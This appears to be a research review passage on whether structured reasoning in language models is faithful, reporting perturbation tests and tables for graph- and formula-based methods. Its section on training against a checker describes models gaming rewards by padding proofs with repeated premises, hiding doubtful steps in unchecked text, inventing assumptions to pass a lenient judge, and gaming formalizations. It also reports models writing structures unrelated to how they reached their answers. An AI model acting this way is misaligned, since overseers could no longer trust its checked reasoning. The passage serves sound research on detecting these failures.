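Structured reasoning is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily faithful. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested faithfulness with tasks in which the structure determines the answer. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false criteria and then gives a total score. The researchers changed some entries and asked for the score again. If the model uses the list, the new score should match the changed entries.

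The experiment covered 12 models on four tasks, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a score that matched its own list 83% of the time, and one that matched both before and after the change 70% of the time. When it had to predict the output of a short program by writing out each step, the figures were 74% and 16%. It could work out the output from the program itself, so it needed the written steps less.

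Models were generally even less likely to follow changes that corrected their mistakes than changes that made a correct step wrong, though a model might reasonably ignore the second kind. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the structure to a tool that calculated the answer.

Senatorov and colleagues applied the same test to their graphs, with the models also stating an answer after the graph. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated answer matched the graph both before and after a change, averaged over the four models:

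| Method | iGSM | MATH | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 2.1 | 1.7 | 28.8 |
| Training by imitation | 44.0 | 21.4 | 49.4 |
| Imitation and reinforcement | 48.2 | 40.2 | 52.4 |

Training clearly strengthened the connection between graph and answer, but the models still failed the test about half the time or more. The reward in these experiments included points for stating the same answer as the graph, so better agreement before any change is partly a direct result of that reward. Agreement after a change is stronger evidence that the models use the graph.

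A model can write a structure that has little to do with its answer. Without training, Qwen3-4B wrote graphs for MATH problems that gave the right result only 13.7% of the time, but the answers it stated after them were right 89.1% of the time. It must have recalled most of those correct answers or found them another way.

The results on GSM8k+, which keeps the original word problems but changes what +, −, × and ÷ mean, are harder to interpret. The prompt gives the new definitions. After training, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result 44.3% of the time under the new definitions, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time and matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized those answers. The model could also have worked through its own graph with ordinary arithmetic, which would give the same answers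 and explain why 42.0% is so close to 44.3%.

If a program calculates the final answer from the graph, the answer depends on what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that the model worked out the answer by writing the graph. A model that had already computed 18 before writing the graph could write operations that lead to 18. The researchers excluded example graphs that ended in a bare number, but a graph that multiplied 18 by 1 would satisfy that rule.

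### What training against a checker can teach

Rewarding a model for passing a checker can encourage changes that don't improve its reasoning. For example, the model may pad its reasoning by repeating premises, since such steps are always valid. Proof-R1's fourth condition guards against this. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) similarly rewards a step only if it is valid and earlier accepted deductions don't already imply it. On ZebraLogic, this raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points over the best method that rewarded only the answer.

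Another risk is that a model leaves its doubtful steps in the text that isn't checked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas may not cover the whole rationale, so every formula can pass while the English contains a gap. The large rise in judged soundness suggests that this was not the main effect in their experiments, but a reward that doesn't depend on the free text doesn't directly train the model to keep it sound.

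As in VeriCoT, LogicTrack's explanation part could let a false step pass because of an invented assumption. The judge's prompt forbids assumptions that fill logical gaps, but it also includes instructions to be lenient and flag only clear conflicts with the given facts. Training a model on the judge's verdicts might teach it to write assumptions that make false steps pass.

Chen's and Zhang's systems limit this by fixing the premises and possible answers as formulas in advance. If the model also had to translate the problem into formulas, the reward would favor translations that make proofs easy, which is the formalization gaming that Kim and colleagues looked for.

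### Reasoning that does not fit

The strictest formats work because they exclude much of what models normally write. A computation graph cannot represent a doubt, a comparison of two approaches or an unknown quantity. Senatorov and colleagues say their method may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning. Zhang and colleagues note that their benchmarks leave out much of the ambiguity and unstated background knowledge in ordinary language.

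Some purely logical arguments don't fit either. Proof-R1's training rules don't allow temporary assumptions, so the steps of an ordinary proof by contradiction can't all pass. Chen and colleagues also removed every problem whose correct answer was "uncertain", because their format requires the last step to prove one of the possible answers. Showing that the premises don't settle a question takes counterexamples, which a chain of deductions can't provide.
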